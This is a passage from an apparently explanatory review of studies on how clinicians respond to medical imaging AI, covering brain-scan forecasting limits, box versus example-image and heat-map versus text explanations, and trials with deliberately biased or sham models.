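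Missing anatomy is harder to test for. BrLP compresses each scan about 140-fold, which might lose a small old stroke or an unusual blood vessel. The decoder could replace it with ordinary tissue, and the predicted scan would then look healthier in that spot than the patient's current one. The regional volumes would hardly change. Puglisi and colleagues don't report how often BrLP adds or removes lesions.

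### A forecast is not the effect of a treatment

Like the Surrey system, BrLP learned from people who could receive ordinary care, so it forecasts what tends to happen under those conditions. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs to know how the same patient would fare with it and without it. *Medical world models* expresses the difference by adding an action to the forecast:

p(next state | present state, action)

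BrLP has no input for a treatment, and adding one would not be enough to predict a treatment's effect. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to patients who are declining quickly. These patients lose 5% of a brain region in a year, but would have lost 6% without the drug. Untreated patients lose 3%. Software trained on these records would predict more damage when the user selected the drug, even though the drug slows the loss.

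To avoid this, researchers have to assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and that similar patients sometimes received the drug and sometimes didn't. A realistic image is not evidence for either assumption. A randomised trial makes the treated and untreated groups comparable by design.

The same problem applies when a user changes the diagnosis. Wan and colleagues designed their system to draw one patient's brain under different assumptions, such as staying healthy or developing Alzheimer's disease. The difference between the two pictures shows how the software associates diagnosis with anatomy, not how much tissue a preventive drug would save.

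Puglisi and colleagues suggest using BrLP to create "digital twins" of trial participants. The software would simulate how each treated person's brain would have changed without treatment, which could reduce the need for a control group. This would be risky if BrLP underestimates progression in Alzheimer's disease, as its developers suspect. Suppose a region of a patient's brain would have shrunk by 6% without the drug, shrinks by 5% with it, and shrinks by 4% in the digital twin. The drug reduced the shrinkage by one percentage point, but the comparison makes it look as if the drug increased it by one. With a randomised control group, the same bias would affect the forecasts for both groups, and much of it would cancel out.

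### No tests with clinicians yet

No published study seems to have tested whether predicted brain scans like these improve clinicians' decisions. The physicians surveyed for *PIE* judged chest X-rays, and the Aachen experiment, the only detailed reader test of predicted future images described here, used images of knees.

A first experiment could compare the four displays. Neurologists would see the same forecast as one generated scan, an average, several generated scans, or an average with a map, and then estimate the probability that the hippocampus will shrink by more than 8%. The correct answer for the patient in the example is 50%, but a neurologist who saw only the average would have little reason to give an estimate close to that.

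## Marked regions or example images: an experiment with 220 physicians

Clinicians haven't yet tested predicted brain scans, but hundreds have taken part in experiments on AI advice about chest X-rays. In a study published in *Radiology* in November 2024, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two ways of explaining such advice. Some physicians saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw the X-ray beside a typical example of the same diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two similar.

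### How the experiment worked

The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, all practising in the United States. Three quarters were still training as residents. The physicians each read eight X-rays online. For each one, they read a short note about the patient, opened the X-ray, and then saw a diagnosis from an AI tool called ChestAId. They could accept the diagnosis, edit it, or reject it and write their own.

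ChestAId was fictional, although the researchers told participants that it performed about as well as experts. A panel of radiologists had chosen the X-rays and written the advice for an earlier experiment, described in *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021). Three radiologists on the new team prepared the boxes and example images. Each physician received correct advice on six X-rays and incorrect advice on two, chosen at random. The researchers also randomly assigned each physician to see either boxes or examples throughout.

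The advice came with a random confidence score between 65% and 94%, which was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The radiologists drew tighter boxes and picked more typical examples when the score was high, so a tight box didn't indicate a correct diagnosis either, and physicians had to judge the X-ray themselves to catch an error.

### Better with correct advice, no better with incorrect advice

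| | Boxes | Example images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses after correct advice | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Correct diagnoses after incorrect advice | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| Average time on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on incorrect advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians made clearly better use of correct advice when it came with boxes. When the advice was incorrect, the difference between the two displays could have been due to chance. The boxes could have made results anywhere from 11 percentage points worse to 6 points better, according to a rough calculation that treats every reading as independent.

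The paper's table understates the uncertainty in these accuracy figures. It gives standard errors of about one percentage point, which match a formula that divides by all 1,735 readings instead of the number in each group. For 45 correct answers out of 191, the usual formula gives about three points. This does not affect the significance tests, which came from separate statistical models.

If the results are taken at face value, physicians shown the boxes make 7.5 more correct diagnoses for every 100 pieces of correct advice and 2.5 fewer for every 100 pieces of incorrect advice. The boxes would therefore raise overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. But with either display, physicians gave a wrong diagnosis about three times out of four when the advice was wrong, so neither display protected them much against the AI's errors.

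The physicians seemed unaware that the display affected them. The researchers estimated that they spent about 17% less time on advice with boxes than on advice with example images, but their ratings of the advice's usefulness and their confidence in their diagnoses didn't differ significantly between the two. They didn't spend significantly longer on incorrect advice than on correct advice. Radiologists rated incorrect advice 1.23 points less useful than correct advice on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with a difference of 0.39 points for the other physicians.

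The random confidence score also had an effect. When the advice was correct, radiologists did significantly better with boxes than with example images only if the score was below 80%, and the other physicians only if it was 80% or more. The researchers suggest that boxes with a high score swayed the less specialised physicians, while radiologists were especially sceptical of examples with a low score. These comparisons are between small subgroups, and the overall pattern was only just significant after correction for multiple tests.

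### A healthy patient and a false pneumonia

One of the eight X-rays was normal, and the incorrect advice for it was a diagnosis of pneumonia in the lingula, a part of the left lung beside the heart.

| Advice | Display | Correct diagnoses | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (correct) | Boxes | 66 of 70 (94%) | 17.3 seconds |
| Normal (correct) | Examples | 85 of 94 (90%) | 13.3 seconds |
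| Pneumonia (incorrect) | Boxes | 6 of 28 (21%) | 16.5 seconds |
| Pneumonia (incorrect) | Examples | 11 of 28 (39%) | 30.2 seconds |

Physicians who saw an example image took more than twice as long over the false diagnosis of pneumonia as over the correct advice. They may have noticed that the patient's lung did not look much like the example. Those who saw a box took about the same time in both cases, and fewer of them recognised that the X-ray was normal. A physician who expects pneumonia inside the box may read an ordinary shadow as disease.

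This explanation fits the numbers, but chance could easily produce a difference between 11 and 6 correct answers out of 28. Another X-ray had the opposite result. The patient had a broken rib, and the incorrect advice was a lung nodule. Six of the 27 physicians shown boxes answered correctly, compared with two of the 31 shown examples. Gaube and colleagues think overlapping ribs on this X-ray could pass for a nodule, so a box around the supposed nodule may have drawn some physicians' attention to the ribs.

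### Simple trust: agreement per second

The researchers wanted to know whether physicians accepted boxed advice without checking it. They calculated a measure that they call simple trust, which in simplified form is:

simple trust = agreement with the advice / seconds spent considering it

Agreement counts as positive and disagreement as negative. A physician who fully accepts the advice after 10 seconds scores +10% per second, and one who accepts it after 25 seconds scores +4%. A physician who rejects it after 10 seconds scores −10%. A score near zero means the physician took a long time to accept or reject the advice.

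Boxes raised the average score by 1.32 compared with examples. The increase was almost the same for correct advice (1.37) and incorrect advice (1.32), and both increases were statistically significant. The researchers therefore warn that boxes could lead to over-reliance. Chien-Ming Huang, a senior author of the study, calls this trust a double-edged sword in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024).

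The measure shows that boxes led to faster agreement even when the advice was wrong, but it can't show why. One physician might look inside the box, see fluid and accept the diagnosis after 10 seconds, while another accepts it after 10 seconds without looking at the X-ray again. Both would score +10%, although only the second relied on the AI without checking. Physicians may also take longer with example images because they have two X-rays to look at, without checking the diagnosis any more carefully.

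The score also combines how much advice physicians accept with how quickly they accept it, which would be better measured separately. After incorrect advice, physicians made about as many wrong diagnoses with boxes as with examples, so much of the increase in simple trust probably came from speed. Faster agreement with wrong advice is concerning, but it is weaker evidence of harm than a rise in wrong diagnoses would have been.

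Software could record whether each physician reopened the X-ray after seeing the advice, and an eye tracker could record whether she looked at anything outside the box. The researchers adjusted for the total time each physician spent viewing the X-ray, but that total includes the time before any advice appeared.

### Compared with no explanation

Every physician in the experiment saw an explanation, so the results can't show whether boxes or examples are better than a diagnosis without an explanation. Two earlier studies with the same X-rays provide some evidence on this.

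Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave physicians only correct advice, with or without marks on the X-ray. The marks raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.66% among physicians in internal and emergency medicine, and by 3.41% among radiologists, which was not significant. This supports the idea that marking the right place helps, but the study couldn't measure over-reliance because it included no incorrect advice.

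Physicians in the 2021 experiment saw no explanations, but each did receive two pieces of incorrect advice. Among radiologists, 28% gave the right diagnosis both times and 28% gave a wrong one both times. Among the other physicians, 17% were right both times and 42% were wrong both times. If the remaining physicians in both groups were right once, radiologists were right about 50% of the time after incorrect advice, and the others about 38%.

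Both figures are well above the 24% and 26% in the later experiment. Perhaps any explanation, whether a box or an example, makes incorrect advice more convincing. But the two studies had different participants and different screens. The 2021 study also presented some of the advice as coming from a human radiologist, whereas the later one described all of it as coming from an AI as good as an expert. These differences could also explain the gap, so the idea still needs to be tested in a trial where one group gets advice without an explanation.

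### Why an expert's box may help more than a computed heat map

Radiologists drew the boxes in this experiment knowing which diagnosis each one had to support, so the box was in the right place when the advice was correct. Comparisons with radiologists' outlines showed that heat maps computed from real models often miss the disease even when the diagnosis is correct. Heat maps also fade gradually, without the definite edge of a box, and can cover half a lung. The accuracy of 92.8% is therefore probably close to the best that marking a region can achieve, and a product with computed heat maps might do worse.

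Physicians also preferred boxes in a survey by Wagner and Schlippe (2026), *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. The 33 participants, a few of them medical students, rated several displays from 1 to 5. For ease of understanding, boxes scored 3.67, no explanation 3.24 and heat maps 2.73. For speeding up the work, boxes scored 3.36 and heat maps 2.06.

An expert's box may be more harmful than a heat map when the advice is wrong. A radiologist who has to illustrate a false pneumonia will choose the most plausible patch of lung. A model that makes the same mistake might have relied on a shortcut, as the COVID-19 detectors did, and an accurate heat map could expose that shortcut. The experiment with ChestAId could not include shortcut errors, because no model made any of the diagnoses.

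### Written explanations and heat maps in "Fool Me Once?"

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested explanations from a real model. Their 85 participants, mostly from the United Kingdom and Romania, ranged from medical students to radiologists in training. All had passed a short test on reading chest X-rays, but none was a specialist radiologist.

Each participant read 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia or fluid in the lungs, and the participant judged whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present. The suggestion was correct for 70% of the X-rays. Participants saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, in random order. The researchers told them that each of the four conditions used a different AI model, although the suggestions all came from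 one.

The written explanations came from a network trained on sentences in real radiology reports. It received the X-ray and the suggested finding, and wrote a sentence or two about the evidence for it. If the system wrongly suggested pneumonia, the network would still describe signs of pneumonia, in the language of a radiologist.

| Display | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Average time per X-ray |
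|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.98 | 36.0 seconds |
| Heat map | 3.11 | 39.6 seconds |
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 seconds |
| Text and heat map | 2.05 | 43.1 seconds |

Participants liked the text best. They also guessed that the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

Accuracy over all the X-rays was about the same with the four displays. But when the AI was wrong, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points lower than with a heat map alone. Adding the heat map to the text therefore prevented about one error for every 14 wrong suggestions. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw text alone, and 63.8% on average with the other displays.

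The evidence that text is worse than no explanation is narrower. It comes from cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong but its explanation contained a fair amount of accurate information. In these cases, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI when they saw text than when they saw no explanation. Some of the differences were also no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the many comparisons they made.

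*Fool Me Once?* also suggests that slow decisions are not always careful. Participants spent longer on each X-ray with text than with a heat map, but were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. They must have spent some of the extra time reading. By the simple trust measure, someone who read a persuasive paragraph and believed it would look more cautious than someone who accepted a box at a glance.

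### How both results can hold

Marking the image led physicians to agree faster with wrong advice in one experiment, but made them less likely to accept it in the other. The first experiment compared boxes with example images and the second compared heat maps with text, so a box could encourage more trust than an example image while a heat map encourages less than text.

The explanations also differed in quality. For *Fool Me Once?*, three experienced radiologists rated how much correct information each one contained, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right. Kayser and colleagues use these ratings to describe four situations.

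| | Explanation contains little correct information | Explanation contains more correct information |
|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong | Revealing: the poor explanation exposes the error | Misleading: the good explanation supports the error |
| AI is right | Confusing: the poor explanation casts doubt on a correct answer | Convincing: the good explanation supports a correct answer |

ChestAId's boxes were probably convincing or misleading in most cases, because experts had made them look reasonable. A computed heat map can also reveal a mistake by the AI. When participants in *Fool Me Once?* correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated the heat map as more useful if it contained less correct information. Text explanations did not show this pattern, perhaps because a fluent sentence about pneumonia sounds sensible even when it describes something that isn't there.

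The combination of text and heat map worked best in the revealing and convincing situations. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation and 7.1 points higher than with text alone, and the researchers report that the combination's benefit remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In the other two situations, heat maps alone lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. A heat map helps when its quality matches that of the diagnosis and does harm when it doesn't, but physicians in practice don't have ratings from three radiologists to help them identify which situation they are in.

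More recent studies also suggest that text mainly increases agreement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of incorrect advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers caution against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

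Specialists with long experience might be harder to mislead than the participants in both chest X-ray experiments, most of whom were students or physicians in training. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin disease, in which explanations made lay people rely more on the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its errors.

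The benefit of adding heat maps might also differ in a clinic. Kayser and colleagues chose their 80 X-rays partly to include explanations ranging from very poor to very good, in roughly equal numbers. A hospital's own software might rarely produce an obviously wrong heat map, even when its diagnosis is wrong, which would give physicians fewer warnings.

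## Clinicians shown deliberately faulty AI

A systematically biased model makes the same mistake across a whole group of patients, such as everyone over 80. A doctor who noticed this could distrust the AI for all those patients, and a heat map over the wrong part of the X-ray might alert her. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this idea in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in December 2023. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

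### How the researchers built in the bias

Each participant read about nine real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot get enough oxygen into the blood or remove enough carbon dioxide. The descriptions included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and recommended treatment.

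Participants reviewed two cases without AI, to measure their baseline accuracy. In six others, an AI model rated the likelihood of each diagnosis. The model was standard in three of these cases and biased in the other three. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives the rule behind each bias.

| Affected diagnosis | When the biased model always rated it as highly likely |
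|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index was 30 or higher |
| COPD | The X-ray had gone through a particular image filter |

Each participant saw only one of these biases, and the model's other two predictions for the same patient were standard. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heat map with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist.

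Real models can acquire similar biases from their training data. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith quote an example from Jenna Wiens, a senior author on the trial. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn that women are at lower risk.

The standard model's heat maps marked relevant areas of the lungs. The age-biased model's maps marked signs of age, such as low bone density. Michigan Engineering published one of these maps, for a patient who did not have pneumonia. It highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faulty maps to be obvious. The COPD bias was probably harder to show on a heat map, because a filter changes the whole X-ray.

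### What the heat maps changed

McKnight's Senior Living, a trade news site, reports the results for every condition. Accuracy here is the share of all diagnostic assessments that were correct.

| AI advice | Heat map | Change from baseline (percentage points) | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | – | 73% |
| Standard model | No | +2.9 | 76% |
| Standard model | Yes | +4.4 | 77% |
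| Biased model | No | −11.3 | 62% |
| Biased model | Yes | −9.1 | 64% |

Accuracy fell by 9.1 points when the faulty AI came with heat maps, and by more when it did not. The effect of the heat maps is the difference between the two falls, a gain of 2.3 points when calculated from unrounded figures, which was not statistically significant. Later papers sometimes cite only the 9.1-point fall, as Afroogh and colleagues do, and readers could mistake it for harm caused by the heat maps.

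If the heat maps had always alerted clinicians to the bias, clinicians would have ignored the biased model and regained all 11.3 points. They regained about a fifth of that, and even this may be due to chance. If every participant completed every case, each group made about 2,000 assessments with the biased model. The margin of error would be about 3 points either way if these assessments were independent, but it must be wider because one clinician's answers tend to resemble each other. The trial therefore shows that the heat maps did not restore accuracy, but they may have prevented nearly half of the loss, had no effect, or made accuracy slightly worse.

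With the standard model, participants were 1.5 points more accurate if they saw heat maps. By the same rough calculation, chance could explain this difference too.

According to MDedge, the biased model mostly lowered specificity, which makes sense because it always reported the disease in certain patients. The heat maps did little to improve specificity. Only one of the model's three predictions was biased, so an average over all three diagnoses would understate the damage to the affected one.

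A hospital's model might behave like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. At face value, the results imply that such a model would raise overall accuracy without heat maps only if the biased group made up less than about 20% of patients:

2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) = 0.20

With heat maps, the limit would be about 33%. The heat maps would make the AI worth using in more hospitals, but patients in the biased group would still be worse off than if their doctors had no AI.

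### Why an obvious fault might not warn anyone

Some clinicians may hardly have looked at the heat map, because it takes longer to interpret than a high likelihood of pneumonia. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues showing that people often follow rules of thumb instead of thinking through an explanation.

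Others may have looked at the heat map without understanding it. Nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. A clinician who doesn't know that a model can infer a patient's age from her bones has little reason to worry when the map highlights them in red.

It is also possible that clinicians saw what the model was responding to and thought it was a real clue. This would be understandable, since networks can detect information in X-rays that radiologists cannot see, as the experiments on race showed. Frail older people also get pneumonia more often, so low bone density might seem relevant.

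The trial did not test any of these explanations. Its groups differed only in the type of bias and in whether they saw heat maps, so it could not measure the effect of more time or of training. The 67% figure makes unfamiliarity a plausible explanation, but it does not show that better-informed clinicians would have resisted the biased model. Bjelogrlic and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Qazi and colleagues in which training in AI did not eliminate over-reliance when physicians used language models for diagnosis.

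A follow-up study could ask clinicians after each case which part of the X-ray the model had used, and whether that part was relevant. Those who answered "the lungs" when the map marked the bones would have missed or misread the map. Those who named the bones and called them relevant would have trusted the model too much. Those who called the bones irrelevant but still diagnosed pneumonia would have understood the map, but it would not have changed their decision.

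That last result is quite possible, because a heat map over the bones does not tell a doctor whether the patient has pneumonia. She still has to weigh the history, the tests and the X-ray with the AI's high rating in mind. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues that found explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easier to check. A heat map over the wrong area gives the doctor a reason to check the AI's answer but does not make it easier to do so.

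Jabbour and colleagues suggest that a written description might work better than an image. A sentence such as "this prediction depends mainly on bone density" would be clearer, if software could identify the feature correctly. But in *Fool Me Once?*, written explanations made wrong suggestions more convincing.

### A placebo for radiologists

Radiologists resisted faulty AI much better in a study of intracranial aneurysms, bulges in brain arteries that can burst. Doctors can find them with CT angiography, a CT scan that shows the blood vessels. In *Development and Validation of a Sham-AI Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a program meant to find almost no aneurysms while raising about as many false alarms as a good program. They wanted a placebo for AI trials, so that radiologists would not know whether they were using a working program.

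Twenty-eight radiologists from seven hospitals read scans of 300 patients, 50 of whom had aneurysms. The standard program processed half of the scans and the sham program processed the other half. After a break, the radiologists read the scans again with the programs swapped. The reported sensitivity and specificity give these counts for the programs alone:

| | Standard program | Sham program |
|---|---|---|
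| Patients with aneurysms correctly flagged, out of 50 | 48 | 0 |
| Other patients falsely flagged, out of 250 | 45 | 60 |

The radiologists made 1,400 readings of patients with aneurysms (28 × 50) before seeing the sham program's suggestions. They were right in 823 of these, a sensitivity of 58.8%. After seeing the suggestions, they changed 44 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 7 of their 577 misses. The net loss of 37 correct answers lowered their sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.8).

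The researchers had set 5 points as the largest loss they would accept. Because the whole interval is below that limit, they conclude that the sham program did not compromise the radiologists' performance. But the interval also excludes zero, so the program probably harmed their performance slightly.

Specificity also fell by 2.6 points, with the same confidence interval. The match is surprising because there were five times as many patients without aneurysms as with them. The fall means that an average radiologist gave false alarms for six or seven more of these 250 patients, although the sham program had flagged 60. Specificity was no better with the standard program, so a good program that raises false alarms may reduce specificity just as much.

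The radiologists rejected most of the false suggestions but accepted many of the correct ones, as their sensitivity was 20.7 percentage points higher with the standard program than with the sham one. They also seem to have rejected or overlooked some correct suggestions. The standard program flagged 96% of the patients with aneurysms, but radiologists using it found only about 77%.

### What the radiologists saw

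The sham-AI study describes "suggestions" but no heat maps. Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, describe the display in more detail for their next trial, which also compares a standard program with a sham one. A radiologist first reads the scan alone and enters the position of every aneurysm she finds. The software then shows only the suspected aneurysms she has not marked, and she decides whether to change her answer. The standard and sham programs look identical.

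If the earlier study used the same display, the radiologists saw marked locations to check, much like the boxes in the chest X-ray experiment. These marks show where the program flagged a possible aneurysm, but not why. The study is therefore good evidence about faulty advice, but not about whether a heat map would have exposed the fault.

On this display, the sham program could not directly contradict a radiologist who had found an aneurysm. If no further marks appeared, she could not tell whether the program had found the same aneurysm or missed it. A display of all the AI's findings would show the disagreement, and radiologists might then abandon more of their correct answers.

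### Why the radiologists did better

| | Respiratory failure trial | Aneurysm study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Radiologists |
| Task | Weigh several kinds of evidence for three diagnoses | Find a bulge in an artery |
| Fault | Repeatedly overrated one disease in certain patients | Missed aneurysms and raised false alarms |
| Order | Saw the AI's rating as part of the case | Read the scan first, then saw suggestions |
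| Heat map | For half of the participants | None described |
| Effect of faulty AI | Accuracy fell by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps | Sensitivity and specificity each fell by 2.6 points |

The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference mattered most. They also measure harm differently. But other experiments suggest that expertise is not enough to protect clinicians from faulty AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The AI's suggested rating was deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 cases.

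| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after correct advice | Correct ratings after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the advice was wrong. These falls partly reflect the benefit of correct advice, so they are not directly comparable with the 11.3-point fall from an unaided baseline. In the respiratory failure trial, the equivalent gap between the standard and biased models was 14.2 points without heat maps.

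Radiologists were more vulnerable to faulty AI with mammograms than with aneurysms, perhaps because mammogram ratings are harder to check. A radiologist can check a suggested aneurysm by looking for a bulge at that point on the artery. A BI-RADS rating is a judgment about how worrying a scan looks, and there may be no single feature that proves it wrong. The cause of respiratory failure is even harder to check from the X-ray alone.

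But false marks can influence even radiologists who are able to check them. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries with and without commercial AI software, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there. These false marks significantly raised the radiologists' suspicion of an aneurysm, and the less experienced ones recommended more aggressive follow-up.

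It is less clear whether doctors resist one kind of error better than the other. Shi's radiologists lost 2.6 points both on patients whose aneurysms the program missed and on patients without aneurysms. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a study of a classifier's own errors in grading knee osteoarthritis, people accepted a wrong answer in 7.8% of readings with AI, judged by an independent radiologist's standard, and all of these answers missed real disease.

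Under the study's original labels, over-reliance was 15.6%, twice the rate in the stricter analysis. Part of the difference arose because the stricter analysis covered only 27 of the 50 images. Still, the result shows that measuring over-reliance requires knowing which answers are wrong. Researchers who plant the errors themselves can be more certain of which answers are wrong, although planted errors may not resemble those a real model would make.

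Of these differences, the order of reading is the easiest to change in a clinic. A radiologist who has already recorded her own answer has something to compare with the AI's. But answering first can also make people reject good advice. The dental students who marked skull X-rays kept most of their own answers, even though the AI was much more accurate. Reading first doesn't always protect people from bad advice either. The radiologists in the Aachen knee study seem to have read first, and the forecasts still changed many of their answers.

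The studies suggest that doctors resist faulty AI best when it makes a specific claim they can check quickly, and when they have already formed their own view. The clinicians in Jabbour's trial had neither advantage, and an odd heat map did not make up for it. Wagner and Schlippe also showed physicians false diagnoses in a survey, and 50% of participants trusted them, averaged over all types of explanation.

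Researchers could test how much the order matters by repeating the respiratory failure trial with one change. Half of the clinicians would enter their own estimate for each diagnosis before seeing the biased model's, and the other half would see everything together, as before. Half of each group would also see heat maps. This would show whether a misplaced heat map is more useful to clinicians who already have a reason to disagree with the AI.

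The next trial by Shi's team will not answer this question, because radiologists in both groups read the scan before the AI analyzes it. The team plans to include 6,450 patients and measure how much a working program improves on a sham one in ordinary care, including the effect on patients' health. Tundra Space's *Assessing the Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, a copy of the registry entry, lists December 2026 as the completion date, and no results seem to have appeared yet.

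## What a heat map adds to a prediction: neurosurgeons and other clinicians

Gliomas are brain tumours that doctors grade by how aggressive they are. The grade a neurosurgeon expects from an MRI scan helps her decide whether to remove the tumour, take a sample or wait. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), gave 35 neurosurgeons an AI grading tool and measured the effects of its predictions and its heat maps separately.

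### Twenty-five scans in three steps

The participants worked in Canada and included 12 attending neurosurgeons, 2 fellows and 21 residents. Each read up to 25 scans online and had to distinguish glioblastoma (grade IV) from grade II or III gliomas. Laboratory analysis of the tumours had already established the correct grades.

For each scan, the doctor first gave her own answer. She then saw the AI's prediction and could change her answer. Finally, she saw a heat map and answered again. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans, or 88%. The researchers drew the heat maps with SmoothGrad, which had been the most faithful of the 16 methods they tested.

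| | Average accuracy | Change from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 82.5% | – |
| With the AI's prediction | 87.7% | +5.2 points (p = 0.002) |
| With the prediction and a heat map | 88.5% | +0.8 points (p = 0.35) |

The statistical tests compared each doctor's own results across conditions and corrected for the number of comparisons. Chance could easily explain the 0.8-point change after doctors saw the heat map. If the heat maps had helped doctors catch the AI's errors, the doctors with both aids should also have done better than the AI alone, but they did not.

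The last row is 6 points higher than the first, which shows unaided reading (p = 0.0004), but 5.2 of those points were gained before anyone had seen a heat map. A developer could still truthfully advertise the full 6 points as the result of "AI with heat maps". As with the predicted knee X-rays from Aachen, only a comparison with the prediction alone can show what the picture adds.

### Thirteen changed answers

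Jin and colleagues also published counts of the individual decisions, so readers can separate the scans the AI graded correctly from those it got wrong.

| Correct answers | Doctor alone | With prediction | With prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right (670 decisions) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| When the AI was wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |

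After seeing the AI's predictions, doctors changed 44 answers to match them, correcting 36 mistakes and making 8 new ones. After seeing the heat maps, they changed only 13 of 759 answers, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), reports that 31% of the decision changes prompted by explanations were incorrect. The figure comes from those four cases and is accurate, but with only 13 changes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 61%.

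In 47 decisions, the doctor and the AI were both wrong after the doctor had seen the prediction. These decisions are more useful to examine, because a heat map that exposed errors should have helped with them. After seeing the heat map, doctors abandoned the shared mistake in three of the 47, and in two other cases they gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. This evidence comes from only three scans, and the researchers question the recorded grade of one that the AI got wrong.

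The study doesn't prove that the heat maps had no effect. The researchers had estimated from a pilot that 13 participants would be enough to detect the large effect of the predictions, but detecting a much smaller effect would require a larger study. The order of the steps may also have reduced the heat maps' effect, because doctors had already answered twice before seeing one and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. A fairer test would show the prediction and the heat map together for some scans and the prediction alone for others, much as the trial of the biased model did with separate groups of clinicians.

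### What the neurosurgeons made of the colours

The five neurosurgeons who gave interviews found the heat maps useful for drawing attention to small second tumours, which are easy to miss beside a large one. But they often couldn't tell what the colour meant. One surgeon, who said that "a picture is never an explanation", wondered whether a red area marked dead tissue in the middle of the tumour, then noticed more dead tissue elsewhere with no colour on it.

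Another surgeon described a rule for disagreements with the AI. If the heat map marked features the surgeon had already considered, the surgeon usually kept the original grade. If it marked something new, the surgeon looked again and often changed the grade. This is a sensible way to catch an overlooked tumour, but it doesn't help when the surgeon and the AI grade the same tumour differently.

A third surgeon saw red areas outside the tumour on the heat map and would not have trusted the prediction even if it was correct. The doctors' ratings of how well each heat map matched their own judgment suggest that judging a prediction by its heat map can lead doctors to reject correct predictions and trust wrong ones. Among four examples that the researchers chose to publish, the heat map for one correct prediction scored 3.1 out of 10, and the heat map for one wrong prediction scored 6.7.

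Most participants usually didn't want an explanation. When the survey asked before each heat map whether they wanted one, 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans, while seven said yes for more than 70%. Participants were more likely to want one when the AI disagreed with them. If a clinic showed heat maps only on request, doctors would therefore be less likely to open one when they agreed with the AI, even if both were wrong. Participants independently made the same mistake as the AI in 39 of the 759 decisions.

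Seeing performance figures raised the doctors' trust more than using the tool did. Their average trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.3 to 6.7 after they saw how accurate the AI had been in testing, and was 6.6 after they had used its predictions and heat maps.

### Approval and accuracy in 51 studies

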